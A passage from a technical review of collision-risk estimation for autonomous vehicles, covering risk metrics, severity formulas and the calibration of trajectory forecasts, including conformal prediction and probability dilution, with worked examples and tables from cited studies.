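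The overstatement can be much larger. Suppose ten cars ahead each have a collision probability of 0.002, and all ten would be in the way only if a truck at the front made an emergency stop. The true total is 0.002, but assuming independence gives almost 0.02. With a limit of 0.01, the planner would reject the plan even though its true risk is a fifth of the limit. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a serious problem in crowds. If each pedestrian and time step adds its own share of risk, the planner may find no acceptable path and the robot may freeze.

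Their method samples scenarios that each contain a complete path for every obstacle, so it accounts for dependence over time and between agents. It looks for a path that avoids collisions in all the sampled scenarios except a few of the most restrictive, which it may discard, rather than estimating a probability for each candidate path. The number of scenarios determines how low a collision probability the method can guarantee. The team reports a computing time on the order of 10 milliseconds, compared with about a second for earlier methods that sampled whole paths. The guarantee applies to the forecast distribution, so it may not hold on the road if the forecast is inaccurate.

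A joint forecast therefore changes the collision probability of a fixed plan most when two or more agents each have a substantial chance of being in the way, or when many small risks have the same cause. It makes no difference if only one agent can conflict with the plan, and hardly any if a few agents each have a small, unrelated chance of getting in the way. Even a large change may not affect the decision. A planner that limits collision probability to 1% would reject the plan at the intersection whether that probability was 0.76 or 1. The joint forecast matters more when the planner compares plans that all carry some risk, or when other drivers may react to the ego vehicle.

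## From collision probability to a measure of risk

To compare plans by the harm they might cause, a planner needs a measure of *risk*, which weights the probability of each collision by its severity. Many warning systems use a simpler method that assumes a single future and measures how close it comes to a collision.

### Measures that assume one future

*Time to collision* (TTC) is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. If the ego vehicle is doing 25 m/s, 20 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the time to collision is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds. *Headway* is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, in this case 20 / 25 = 0.8 seconds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules from the company Mobileye, gives the smallest gap that would still prevent a collision if the car ahead suddenly braked:

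minimum gap = v × r + ½ × a × r² + (v + a × r)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, and r is the ego vehicle's response time. The ego vehicle may still accelerate at a during that time and then brakes at b, while the car ahead brakes at B. The table uses r = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Measure, for a gap of 20 m | Ego vehicle 25 m/s, car ahead 20 m/s | Both 25 m/s |
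|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 4 s | none |
| Headway | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Minimum gap under RSS | 72 m | 58 m |

Time to collision is undefined when both vehicles travel at the same speed, however small the gap. RSS covers that case, but the minimum safe distance it gives depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the car ahead is assumed to brake at 4 m/s² instead of 8, the distance falls from 72 metres to 47.

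Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskNet*, object that all three measures rest largely on deterministic assumptions. If the time to collision (TTC) with the car ahead is 4 seconds, it stays at 4 seconds even when that car has a 0.9 probability of leaving the lane within three seconds, so TTC can overstate the risk. The usual form of TTC also applies only to cars in the same lane and gives no warning of a car that is about to move in, which is a more dangerous mistake.

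Two-dimensional versions of TTC account for sideways movement, but they still assume constant velocity. Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions*, simulated a car that moved into the ego vehicle's lane with a sideways acceleration of 0.267 m/s². One second into the manoeuvre, the car was moving sideways at only 0.27 m/s. At that speed it would have needed another 6 seconds to close the remaining 1.6 metres, and an ego vehicle going 3 m/s faster would have passed it by then. But the car kept accelerating sideways, and the two vehicles collided after another 2.7 seconds.

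Measures such as time to collision (TTC) are not probabilities. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a threshold such as "TTC below 3 seconds" identifies near misses but does not measure how likely a crash is. Traffic researchers estimate that likelihood from near misses using extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends it to the point of collision. They have used it to estimate short-term crash risk across whole road networks.

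### Risk as a sum over outcomes

The metric that Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang developed at Delft University of Technology starts from a forecast with three modes for each surrounding vehicle: it keeps its lane, moves left or moves right. At each future moment, the metric adds up the modes, and the result for the whole forecast is the highest value reached:

risk = maximum over time of the sum, over modes, of mode probability × collision probability in that mode × expected severity

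Suppose the ego vehicle can either pass close to a car that may drift sideways, or leave it more room by moving into the oncoming lane, where another car may appear around a bend. All the cars weigh 1,500 kg, and the severities come from the Delft formula explained below.

| | Pass close by | Use the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mode | The car drifts over | An oncoming car appears |
| Mode probability | 0.2 | 0.01 |
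| Collision probability in that mode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total collision probability | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Relative speed | 3 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Severity | 1,690 J | 169,000 J |
| Risk | 34 J | 169 J |

The first plan's scrape is 20 times as likely as the second plan's head-on crash, but the head-on crash is 100 times as severe. The second plan therefore carries five times the risk, although a planner that compared only collision probabilities would choose it.

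Taking the maximum over time avoids counting one long overlap at several time steps, but it can miss part of the risk. If one collision is possible after one second and an unrelated one after three, only the greater risk counts. Liu and colleagues instead add up the risk over the whole forecast, weighting each time step. As with adding collision probabilities, the total depends on the length of the steps unless the weights correct for it.

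Adding risks across agents is easier than combining collision probabilities, because expected values add whether or not the agents act independently. At the intersection with cars A and B, a plan that would hit whichever car enters has an expected severity of 0.6 times the severity of hitting A plus 0.4 times the severity of hitting B. The joint forecast and the separate forecasts give the same expected severity, as long as one collision doesn't change the chance of another.

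### Estimating severity

The Delft formula assumes that the two vehicles move on together after the impact. The ego vehicle's speed then changes by a share of the relative speed that depends on the two masses, and severity is the kinetic energy that corresponds to this change:

severity = ½ × ego mass × (other mass / (ego mass + other mass) × relative speed)²

The next table applies the formula to both parties when a 1,500 kg ego vehicle hits something at a relative speed of 10 m/s.

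| Other party | Ego speed change | Other's speed change | Ego severity | Other's severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, 90 kg | 0.6 m/s | 9.4 m/s | 0.2 kJ | 4.0 kJ |
| Car, 1,500 kg | 5.0 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 18.8 kJ | 18.8 kJ |
| Truck, 15,000 kg | 9.1 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 62.0 kJ | 6.2 kJ |

Absorbed energy is a poor measure of injury when the people involved have different protection. An unprotected cyclist whose speed changes by 9.4 m/s is in much greater danger than a belted driver whose speed changes by 5 m/s, but this measure rates the cyclist's harm as lower because a light body absorbs little energy. Liu and colleagues include a factor for the type of road user, but it represents the danger that user poses to the ego vehicle.

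The angle matters because it determines the relative speed. In *CooperRisk*, a system that combines the sensors of several vehicles and roadside units, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) calculate it as

relative speed = √(v² + u² − 2 × v × u × cos(angle))

For two cars at 15 m/s, this gives 0 if they travel in the same direction, 21 m/s at a right angle and 30 m/s head-on. The formula then multiplies the result by the ego vehicle's share of the total mass. As printed, that gives the other vehicle's change in speed, although the risk map is meant to show the danger to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle is a car that hits a truck, the formula gives the truck's change of 0.9 m/s instead of the car's 9.1 m/s. The formula also leaves out which part of each car is struck, although a blow to a door is usually worse for the people behind it than for those in the striking car.

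The choice of formula can reverse a decision. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the energy. Raising the relative speed from 3 to 30 m/s increases the relative-speed term of its severity score by only 57%, compared with a hundredfold increase under the Delft formula. If that term alone set the severity, passing close by would again be the riskier plan in the example, by a factor of about 13. Neither formula comes from injury records, so such a ranking needs checking against injury data before a planner uses it.

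In the propositions to the Delft dissertation *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, Jiao argues that estimating the likelihood of a collision should come before estimating its severity. This suits a warning system, which should react to any likely collision, but a planner choosing between two imperfect paths has more need to consider severity.

### Whose risk counts

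Most risk measures include only the danger to the ego vehicle, so they treat hitting the cyclist in the table as almost harmless. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared minimising the ego vehicle's risk (egoistic), everyone else's risk (altruistic), and the average of the two (collective).

Two drivers can face different risks even if their vehicles are identical, because each is uncertain about different things. A driver overtaking through another's blind spot may know exactly where both cars are going, while the other driver doesn't know the overtaking car is there. The planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the ego vehicle's next move.

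The team simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on a US highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the ego vehicle's risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the score per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one left turn, the collective planner let an approaching car pass, while the egoistic planner went ahead of it. But the collective planner was not always more cautious. At a merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly sure what it would do, and braked to join behind them when they were not. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk because it put too much of the risk on the ego vehicle.

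These are changes in the score that the planner was minimising, and they may not lead to fewer crashes. The simulated vehicles didn't react to the ego vehicle. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models for estimating it are still at an early stage.

### Do forecasts give earlier warnings?

The Delft study provides the clearest evidence for an earlier warning. It simulated 400 cut-ins at different speeds, 85 of which ended in a crash. The table includes an older risk metric that assumes a fixed spread of accelerations instead of using a learned forecast.

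| Measure | Threshold | Average warning before the crash | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 3 s | 1.31 s | at least 48, all missed crashes |
| Older risk metric, assumed accelerations | 50 J | 2.49 s | 0 |
| Delft metric, learned forecast | 100 J | 3.43 s | 0 |

The learned forecast gave warnings almost a second earlier than the older metric, with no false alarms in the 315 safe cases. However, every cut-in followed the same sideways path, and Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 400 cases they used for the comparison. They examined only one real cut-in closely. In that case, the human driver braked, but the collision probability computed from the forecast was near zero, and the metric matched the driver's caution only after the researchers widened the forecast by several metres.

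Lei and colleagues tested CooperRisk on recordings from 24 urban intersections by checking whether the planned paths overlapped the recorded paths of other road users. With shared sensors, the collision rate was 0.04 with CooperRisk's own forecaster and 0.08 with either of two substitutes. With only the ego vehicle's sensors, the rates were 0.08 and 0.09. All versions used the same risk map, so the experiment compares forecasters and doesn't test the risk measure against a simpler one. When they supplied the true positions of all objects, the rate was 0.00 for all three forecasters, which suggests that most of the collisions began with detection errors. The paper gives neither the number of plans tested nor any warning times.

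Engineers also use risk scores to search recorded driving for hazardous scenes. Xiong's team trained a network on one collection of traffic recordings and tested it on another, FLUID, from busy intersections with traffic lights. Given a random dangerous scene and a random safe one, the network ranked the dangerous scene higher 79% of the time, compared with 68% for headway. About 200 of the network's 1,000 highest-ranked scenes were false alarms, compared with 268 for headway. But headway did better in the top 100, with 2 false alarms to the network's 5.

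Those false-alarm rates would probably be much higher in ordinary traffic, where dangerous scenes are rarer. More than half of the test scenes must have been dangerous, because another measure ranked scenes no better than chance and 58% of its top 1,000 were still dangerous. That measure was the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next arriving.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a learned monitor on the plans of four driving networks, with 67 to 115 collision episodes for each. The monitor detected 34% to 54% of the episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, but detecting 71% to 84% meant accepting one every 30 seconds. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compared four planners using only 13 to 15 clips for each. Its forecast-based risk score and the collision rate agreed on the two safest planners but not on the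 order of the other two.

Forecasts can also cause false alarms. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) compared forecasts with recordings in which no further crash occurred, and counted a false crash if any of 20 forecast runs crossed another vehicle's real path. If each run had an independent 1% chance of doing so, 18% of safe scenes would count as crashes. To reduce such false alarms, a warning system should weight each predicted collision by its probability.

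### Rare dangers and ordinary training data

Xiong and colleagues argue that forecasters understate danger because their training rewards a small average error, and most driving is uneventful. Suppose one driver in a thousand brakes so hard that the usual forecast is off by 20 metres. Ignoring that possibility adds only 2 centimetres to the average error, but it may remove the only predicted future in which the ego vehicle crashes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, add that engineers usually design the risk formula separately from the forecaster. A more accurate forecaster may therefore not give better warnings, and a formula that suits one forecaster may not suit its replacement. For this reason, the Delft metric needed twice its predecessor's threshold.

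Li's team skip the forecast and train a network to judge which of two moments is more dangerous. A moment just before a crash should score higher than an earlier one, a moment from a near-crash higher than one from normal driving, and a smaller gap higher than a larger one. They used 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from 100 instrumented cars, then tested the network on crashes from SHRP2, a larger US study of everyday driving. The table compares the network with two-dimensional TTC and with the measure from *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, which learns normal spacing from ordinary driving and flags unusually small gaps.

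| Measure | False-alarm rate, 100 cars | False-alarm rate, SHRP2 | Warning time, 100 cars | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 19.9% | 48.0% | 3.29 s | 1.83 s |
| Unusual spacing | 17.2% | 23.5% | 3.49 s | 2.63 s |
| Learned from pairs | 2.9% | 14.2% | 4.32 s | 5.96 s |

The false-alarm rates are averages over settings that catch at least 90% of the dangerous sequences, and the warning times are for settings at which at least 90% of warnings are correct. The network trained on pairs warned earlier and raised fewer false alarms. Part of its advantage may come from Li and colleagues' exclusion of safe sequences with braking above 1.5 m/s², which makes the remaining ones easier to recognise as safe. They also didn't test a forecast-based measure, so the result doesn't show that their method beats one.

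The other remedy is to keep the forecaster and add physical measures of danger. Xiong's network learns to predict a risk score along with the paths. The score combines the energy of a possible collision with a danger zone ahead of each vehicle that grows with speed. In *From Cues to Horizons*, Ning, Bian and colleagues (2026) give their forecaster a risk score based on how close two vehicles will come and how soon, assuming constant velocity. For the car 20 metres ahead with a closing speed of 5 m/s, that time is again 4 seconds, but the network learns how much weight to give it.

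Ning's model had a lower error five seconds ahead than earlier forecasters, by 25.0% on German motorways and by 29.1% on SHRP2 recordings, which include crashes and near-crashes. The second figure is a best-of-K score, which counts only the most accurate of K predicted paths. A model can therefore score well by including a path that ends in a crash, even if it gives that path a probability far too low to trigger a warning.

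## Checking and correcting the stated probabilities

A collision probability can be no more accurate than the forecast behind it. If a forecast gives car A a 0.6 probability of entering the intersection and A waits, the forecast may still have been right, so engineers can judge such probabilities only over many cases. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a probability of 0.6 happen about 60% of the time. It is overconfident if it states too little uncertainty for the errors it makes, and underconfident if it states too much. The driverless-taxi company Zoox has already issued a recall over an overconfident forecast.

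### Mode probabilities

The basic check sorts past forecasts into bins by their stated probability and counts how often the event happened in each bin. A plot of observed frequency against stated probability is a *reliability diagram*, and a calibrated forecaster follows its diagonal. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

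| Stated probability | Forecasts | Event happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 75 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |

In this example, the error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.055. The forecaster is overconfident at both low and high probabilities, because unlikely events happen more often than stated and likely ones less often.

A model with a small average calibration error can still be far off in one range of probabilities. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, forecast lane changes on German motorways up to four seconds ahead. The better of their two models had a calibration error of 0.056, but when it gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, drivers changed lanes much more often than predicted. A planner depends on the probability most in this range, because the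 drivers' intentions are still unclear.

The result also depends on the mix of cases. Kılınç's team measured accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of left changes, right changes and cars that kept their lane. If they checked calibration on the same mix, the lane-change probabilities would be far too high on a real motorway. Evidence that gives a 50% probability of a lane change when two cars in three change lanes gives only about 2.6% when one car in twenty does.

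Leaderboard scores cannot replace a calibration check. Waymo's precision score, for example, depends only on how the confidences rank the paths, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. *ModeSeq* (2024) nevertheless describes the score as rewarding calibrated confidences.

Engineers also need to check the probabilities of the joint events that the planner relies on, not just each agent's forecast. At the intersection, the separate forecasts for A and B are both calibrated, but multiplying them gives the wrong probabilities for what the two cars do together.

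### Regions for positions

For a Gaussian forecast, the natural check is whether the car ends up inside a stated region as often as it should. The region is an ellipse, and the check uses the error scaled by the stated standard deviations:

D² = (error along the road / σ along)² + (error across the road / σ across)²

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a fuller version that also allows for correlation between the two errors. If the forecast is right, D² exceeds a value c with probability exp(−c/2). This probability is 0.05 when c = 5.99, so the 95% ellipse contains every position with D² of at most 5.99. Suppose the errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it. A car 3 metres ahead of its expected position and 0.8 metres to the side has D² = (3/2)² + (0.8/0.5)² = 4.81, so it is inside the ellipse. If the car is 1 metre to the side instead,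 D² is 6.25 and it is outside.

In two dimensions, ellipses of one, two and three standard deviations should contain 39%, 86% and 99% of positions, respectively. The familiar 95% for two standard deviations applies in one dimension.

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, made this comparison for pedestrians with Social-LSTM, a recurrent network that accounts for nearby people. In the ETH recordings, the two-standard-deviation regions contained only about 68% of the true positions. In the ZARA recordings, the one-standard-deviation regions contained 67%, far more than the expected 39%. The same design, trained in the same way, was overconfident on ETH and underconfident on ZARA, so no fixed safety factor could have corrected both.

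Overall coverage can also be good while coverage is dangerously low in a minority of cases. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that forecast errors fall into a low-error group and a high-error group, and that the high-error group contains 5.9% to 42.3% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. For example, if one case in ten is difficult, and the regions have 99% coverage in the easy cases and 59% in the difficult ones, overall coverage is still 95%.

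### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

A useful forecast needs more than calibration. If cars enter an intersection first in 60% of encounters, a forecaster that always states 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but gives every driver the same probability. A *proper score* rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish cases, because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

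The negative log-likelihood is a proper score. *DD-MDN* (2026), which trains a model of human movement with it, splits it into two parts for a single Gaussian. In one dimension, apart from a constant, they are

score = ½ × (error / σ)² + log σ

The first part penalises errors that are large for the stated spread, and the second penalises a wide spread. The average score is lowest when σ equals the real size of the errors. Halving σ from that value raises the average score by 0.81, while doubling it raises the score by 0.32, so the score penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

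The *Brier score* is the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Each squared difference is at most 1, so a few extreme misses can't dominate the average. But this limit also makes the score almost insensitive to errors on rare events. If the true collision probability is 0.001, a forecaster that always states zero scores 0.001 on average, while one that states the truth scores 0.000999. Under the log-likelihood, the first forecaster's penalty becomes infinite as soon as one collision occurs. Engineers should check both scores for collision probabilities, because a serious error may barely change the Brier score, and the log-likelihood can depend on a few cases.

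### Whole paths and several agents

When coverage is 95% at each of ten steps, between 50% and 95% of paths stay inside their regions throughout. The share is 95% if all the misses occur in the same 5% of paths, 60% if they are independent (0.95^10), and 50% if no path misses twice. Real misses tend to cluster because errors persist from one step to the next, but they don't all occur in the same 5% of paths. The same arithmetic applies to ten agents at one moment.

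*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) divides the allowed misses equally among the steps. For 95% coverage over ten steps, each region has to cover 99.5%. With Gaussian errors, this raises the limit on D² from 5.99 to 10.6 and enlarges each region by 77%. For ten agents over ten steps, each region would have to cover 99.95%.

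Another method gives each path a single score, such as its largest scaled error at any step, and sets the regions from those scores. The regions can be smaller because the score reflects how misses tend to occur together. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) uses one score per path, and its guarantee covers all the chosen times at once, but not the moments between them. For a joint forecast, the score can be the largest error of any agent in the scene. Mészáros (2026), in *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving*, likewise prefers distributions over whole trajectories, because using a separate distribution for each time step leads to more conservative plans.

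### The collision probability itself

A forecast can have well-calibrated mode probabilities and still give poor collision probabilities. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) checked both in simulated towns, using a forecaster that can combine a car's own detections with those of roadside sensors and other vehicles. The calibration error of the mode probabilities was about 0.01. To test the collision probabilities, the team sent 15 imaginary cars at constant speed through each of 5,962 recorded moments and compared the predicted risk with the collisions that would have occurred, finding an error of about 0.07.

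The method overestimated medium risks. A predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed frequency of 0.24, and one of 0.75 to 0.57. The method treats agents as independent, which the team describes as an approximation. It also underestimated the lowest risks, since 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit an agent when the method used only the car's own detections. Roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%.

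Better forecasts would have removed only some of the remaining errors. In a related comparison, 2.8% of paths rated zero-risk hit an agent, and 1.8% still did when the team replaced the forecasts with the true futures. The collisions that remained probably involved agents that no sensor had detected. Adjusting the mode probabilities can't correct such errors, so the collision probability needs a separate check.

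### Adjusting the numbers after training

The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*. It raises every mode probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one:

new p(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / sum of p(j)^(1/T) over all modes

With T = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.91 and 0.09. A T below 1 makes the forecast more confident. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.9 and 0.1, which reverses the square-root distortion that Thiede and Brahma derived for models trained on the closest of many paths. Changing T does not change the ranking of the modes. Engineers choose T on data not used to train the model, usually by maximizing log-likelihood. The equivalent for a Gaussian is to multiply every standard deviation by the same factor.

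A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident in some situations and underconfident in others. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) therefore uses one temperature for each forecast horizon and raises it when the camera image looks unusual, which moves the probabilities towards 0.5. In *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022), which concerns cameras that watch the driver, temperature scaling helped overall but left the model too confident about rare activities. The same may happen with dangerous manoeuvres, which are also rare.

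*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It replaces each stated probability with a value from a curve fitted to the observed frequencies and constrained only never to decrease. It reduced the calibration error of Kılınç's lane-change model from 0.056 to 0.022 without loss of accuracy. In an earlier forecasting study that the team cite, temperature scaling reduced the error only from 0.043 to 0.038. However, *Can We Trust You?* (2019) points out that applying isotonic regression to positions turns a Gaussian into some other distribution, so fast formulas for Gaussian collision probabilities no longer apply.

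Ensembles change the forecast before any such correction. Averaging several models makes extreme probabilities more moderate when the models disagree, which helps if each model is overconfident but doesn't guarantee calibration. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, both the deep ensemble and the dropout version were underconfident at most levels on the highD motorway recordings, with calibration errors of 0.12 and 0.17 respectively.

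### Training for calibration

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue for correcting the problem during training. If a forecaster's Gaussians are right, D² should follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Their training loss adds the distance between that distribution and the observed values of D² to the distance between the forecast and true positions.

The measure of success was the gap between expected and observed coverage, averaged over 100 confidence levels. For Social-LSTM, the average gap over four sets of recordings fell from 0.120 with ordinary log-likelihood training to 0.070. The gap fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of four network designs and four sets of recordings.

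Overfitting is a more likely cause of D² being pushed towards zero than log-likelihood training, which the team blame. Log-likelihood training can't be the whole explanation, because the log-likelihood is a proper score, so the true distribution scores best given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. A network that has memorised its training paths makes small errors on them, and so learns spreads that are too narrow for new paths. The team report overfitting on the small ETH dataset.

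Better calibration sometimes came with much less accurate forecasts. On the ETH dataset, one network's coverage gap fell from 0.157 to 0.060, but its average position error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres. When a simulated robot used the forecasts to move through recorded crowds, its success rate rose in ten of the sixteen cases, fell in five and stayed the same in one.

Training can also target the mode probabilities. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses a squared error similar to the Brier score, plus a penalty term. Its model also outputs how much evidence supports each probability, so a planner can distinguish a well-founded 0.6 from a guess. *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021) blurred the recorded positions used as training targets, which reduced the calibration error for pedestrians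 from 8.6% to 4.6%, a lower error than temperature scaling gave.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* leaves the forecaster alone and sets the size of its regions from past errors. With 199 calibration cases and a target of 95%, it works as follows:

1. Run the forecaster on 199 cases that it did not see in training, and record the error in each. The error can be a distance in metres or a scaled distance such as D.
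2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 190th smallest, because (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190.
4. For each new forecast, draw a region that contains every position with an error up to that value.

If the 190th smallest error is 2.4 metres, every region is a circle with a radius of 2.4 metres. With scaled distances, the regions are larger where the predicted uncertainty is higher. The method works because the new case is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so its probability of being among the first 190 is 190/200. The errors need not follow a bell curve, and any kind of network can be used, but the new case must come from the same mix of traffic as the calibration cases. This may no longer hold when the ego vehicle's actions change how others drive. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses this problem.

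The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and over situations. With 199 calibration cases, the true coverage of a particular set of regions has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so 92% or 98% would not be surprising. In *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage for vehicle forecasts averaged 0.950 over 500 calibration runs but varied from run to run. Coverage can also vary between situations. In one simulation in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026), a standard method covered 92% of whole sequences, but apparently only about 68% in some parts of the data.

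On highD, conformal regions calibrated on 685 cases reached their overall coverage target. They contained 95.4% of positions for the ensemble and 95.7% for the dropout version, counting each time step separately. The ensemble's regions were 19% narrower, with an average width of 2.11 against 2.61, so a better forecaster gives smaller regions for the same coverage. Both versions still had a calibration error of 0.11 at other confidence levels.

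Results for different driving situations are less reassuring. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calibrated separate regions for four kinds of situation in nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,300 hours of real driving. The forecasts extended eight seconds ahead, and a path counted as covered only if it stayed inside the region at every step.

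| Situation | Coverage, 80% target | Average area | Coverage, 95% target | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 84.8% | 41 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane change | 82.7% | 69 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 303 m² | 95.8% | 1,312 m² |

At intersections, the 95% regions are as large as a square 36 metres on each side. A planner that had to stay out of such a region could not cross most intersections. The test was also lenient, because a path counted as covered if it stayed inside the region around any one of the forecast modes, whereas a planner may have to avoid them all. Even so, coverage during lane changes fell short of 95%. By the team's criterion, forecasts with the 80% target remained reliable for 3.9 seconds in normal driving but only 1.1 seconds at intersections. Braking to a stop from 36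 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds, not counting reaction time.

These figures support one of Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues' two objections to conformal prediction, which is that a correction after training doesn't improve the regions themselves. When the forecasting model can't distinguish a left turn from a right turn, conformal prediction can only produce a region large enough to cover both. Their other objection is that the method needs separate data, and small datasets don't have enough to set aside. This is a real problem for pedestrian datasets but a minor one for vehicle datasets with hundreds of thousands of scenes.

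Training for calibration does not guarantee calibrated forecasts, however, and it also works less well in locations that were not in the training data. For the most recent network the team tested, the average coverage gap was 0.056 when training and test data came from the same locations and 0.152 when they came from different ones. The comparison did not include a conformal method, so it doesn't show which approach gives smaller regions at equal coverage.

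Engineers can both train a forecaster to state realistic spreads and apply conformal prediction to its scaled errors. They can then check coverage separately for lane changes, intersections and other difficult situations. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) adds a safeguard by applying conformal prediction to the calibration error of its safety forecasts. In its simulations, the resulting bounds held in more than 95% of cases.

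A conformal region can't replace a collision probability, because it gives how often the car will be inside it but not where. A plan that avoids a 95% region could have a collision probability anywhere from practically zero to almost 5%.

### When more uncertainty looks safer

Since overconfidence is dangerous, widening every forecast seems a cautious remedy. Beyond a certain point it has the opposite effect, known as *probability dilution*. Suppose that the ego vehicle and another car are circles whose radii add up to R, and that their expected positions are d apart. The other car's position has a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A collision occurs if the other car's centre lies within R of the ego vehicle's centre. The probability is roughly the density at that point multiplied by the area of a circle of radius R:

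P ≈ 1 / (2πσ²) × exp(−d² / (2σ²)) × πR² = R² / (2σ²) × exp(−d² / (2σ²))

The exponential grows with σ, because a wider distribution reaches further towards the ego vehicle. The factor R² / (2σ²) shrinks, because the same total probability is spread over a larger area. With d = 10 metres and R = 2 metres, the results are:

| Standard deviation σ | R² / (2σ²) | exp(−d² / (2σ²)) | Collision probability |
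|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.222 | 0.0039 | 0.09% |
| 7 m | 0.041 | 0.36 | 1.5% |
| 20 m | 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.44% |

The formula is rough for small σ because the density changes noticeably across the circle. For σ = 3 metres the exact figure is 0.13%, but the exact values show the same rise and fall.

To find the peak, take the logarithm of P and set its derivative with respect to σ to zero:

−2/σ + d²/σ³ = 0, so σ = d / √2

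In this example, the collision probability peaks when the uncertainty σ is 7.1 metres, where it equals R² / (e × d²), or 1.5%. A planner with a limit of 0.5% would reject the plan for any σ between about 3.9 and 18.6 metres, but accept it at a σ of 20 metres. If the distance d were 20 metres, the peak would be only 0.37%, so the planner would not reject the plan at any σ.

The calculation itself is correct, because a car that could be anywhere within tens of metres probably won't be in any particular spot. The danger arises when a poor sensor or an engineer's added margin makes σ large, because lack of information then makes the plan look safer. One safeguard is to use the peak value whenever the stated σ exceeds d / √2, so that the estimated collision probability never falls as uncertainty grows.

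### A test with deliberately wrong uncertainty

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested what miscalibration does to a planner. They simulated a small wheeled robot, with a top speed of 1 m/s, travelling 36 metres through pedestrians in a featureless corridor. The planner allowed for uncertainty in the robot's own position (localization) and in the pedestrians' future positions. The team made each too narrow or too wide and ran every setting at least 100 times. These are the results for the most crowded of three scenes:

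| Forecast uncertainty | Localization uncertainty | Reached the goal | Average speed | Predicted risk | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Too narrow | 87.7% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Too narrow | Too wide | 47.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Too wide | Too narrow | 95.4% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too wide | Too wide | 67.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

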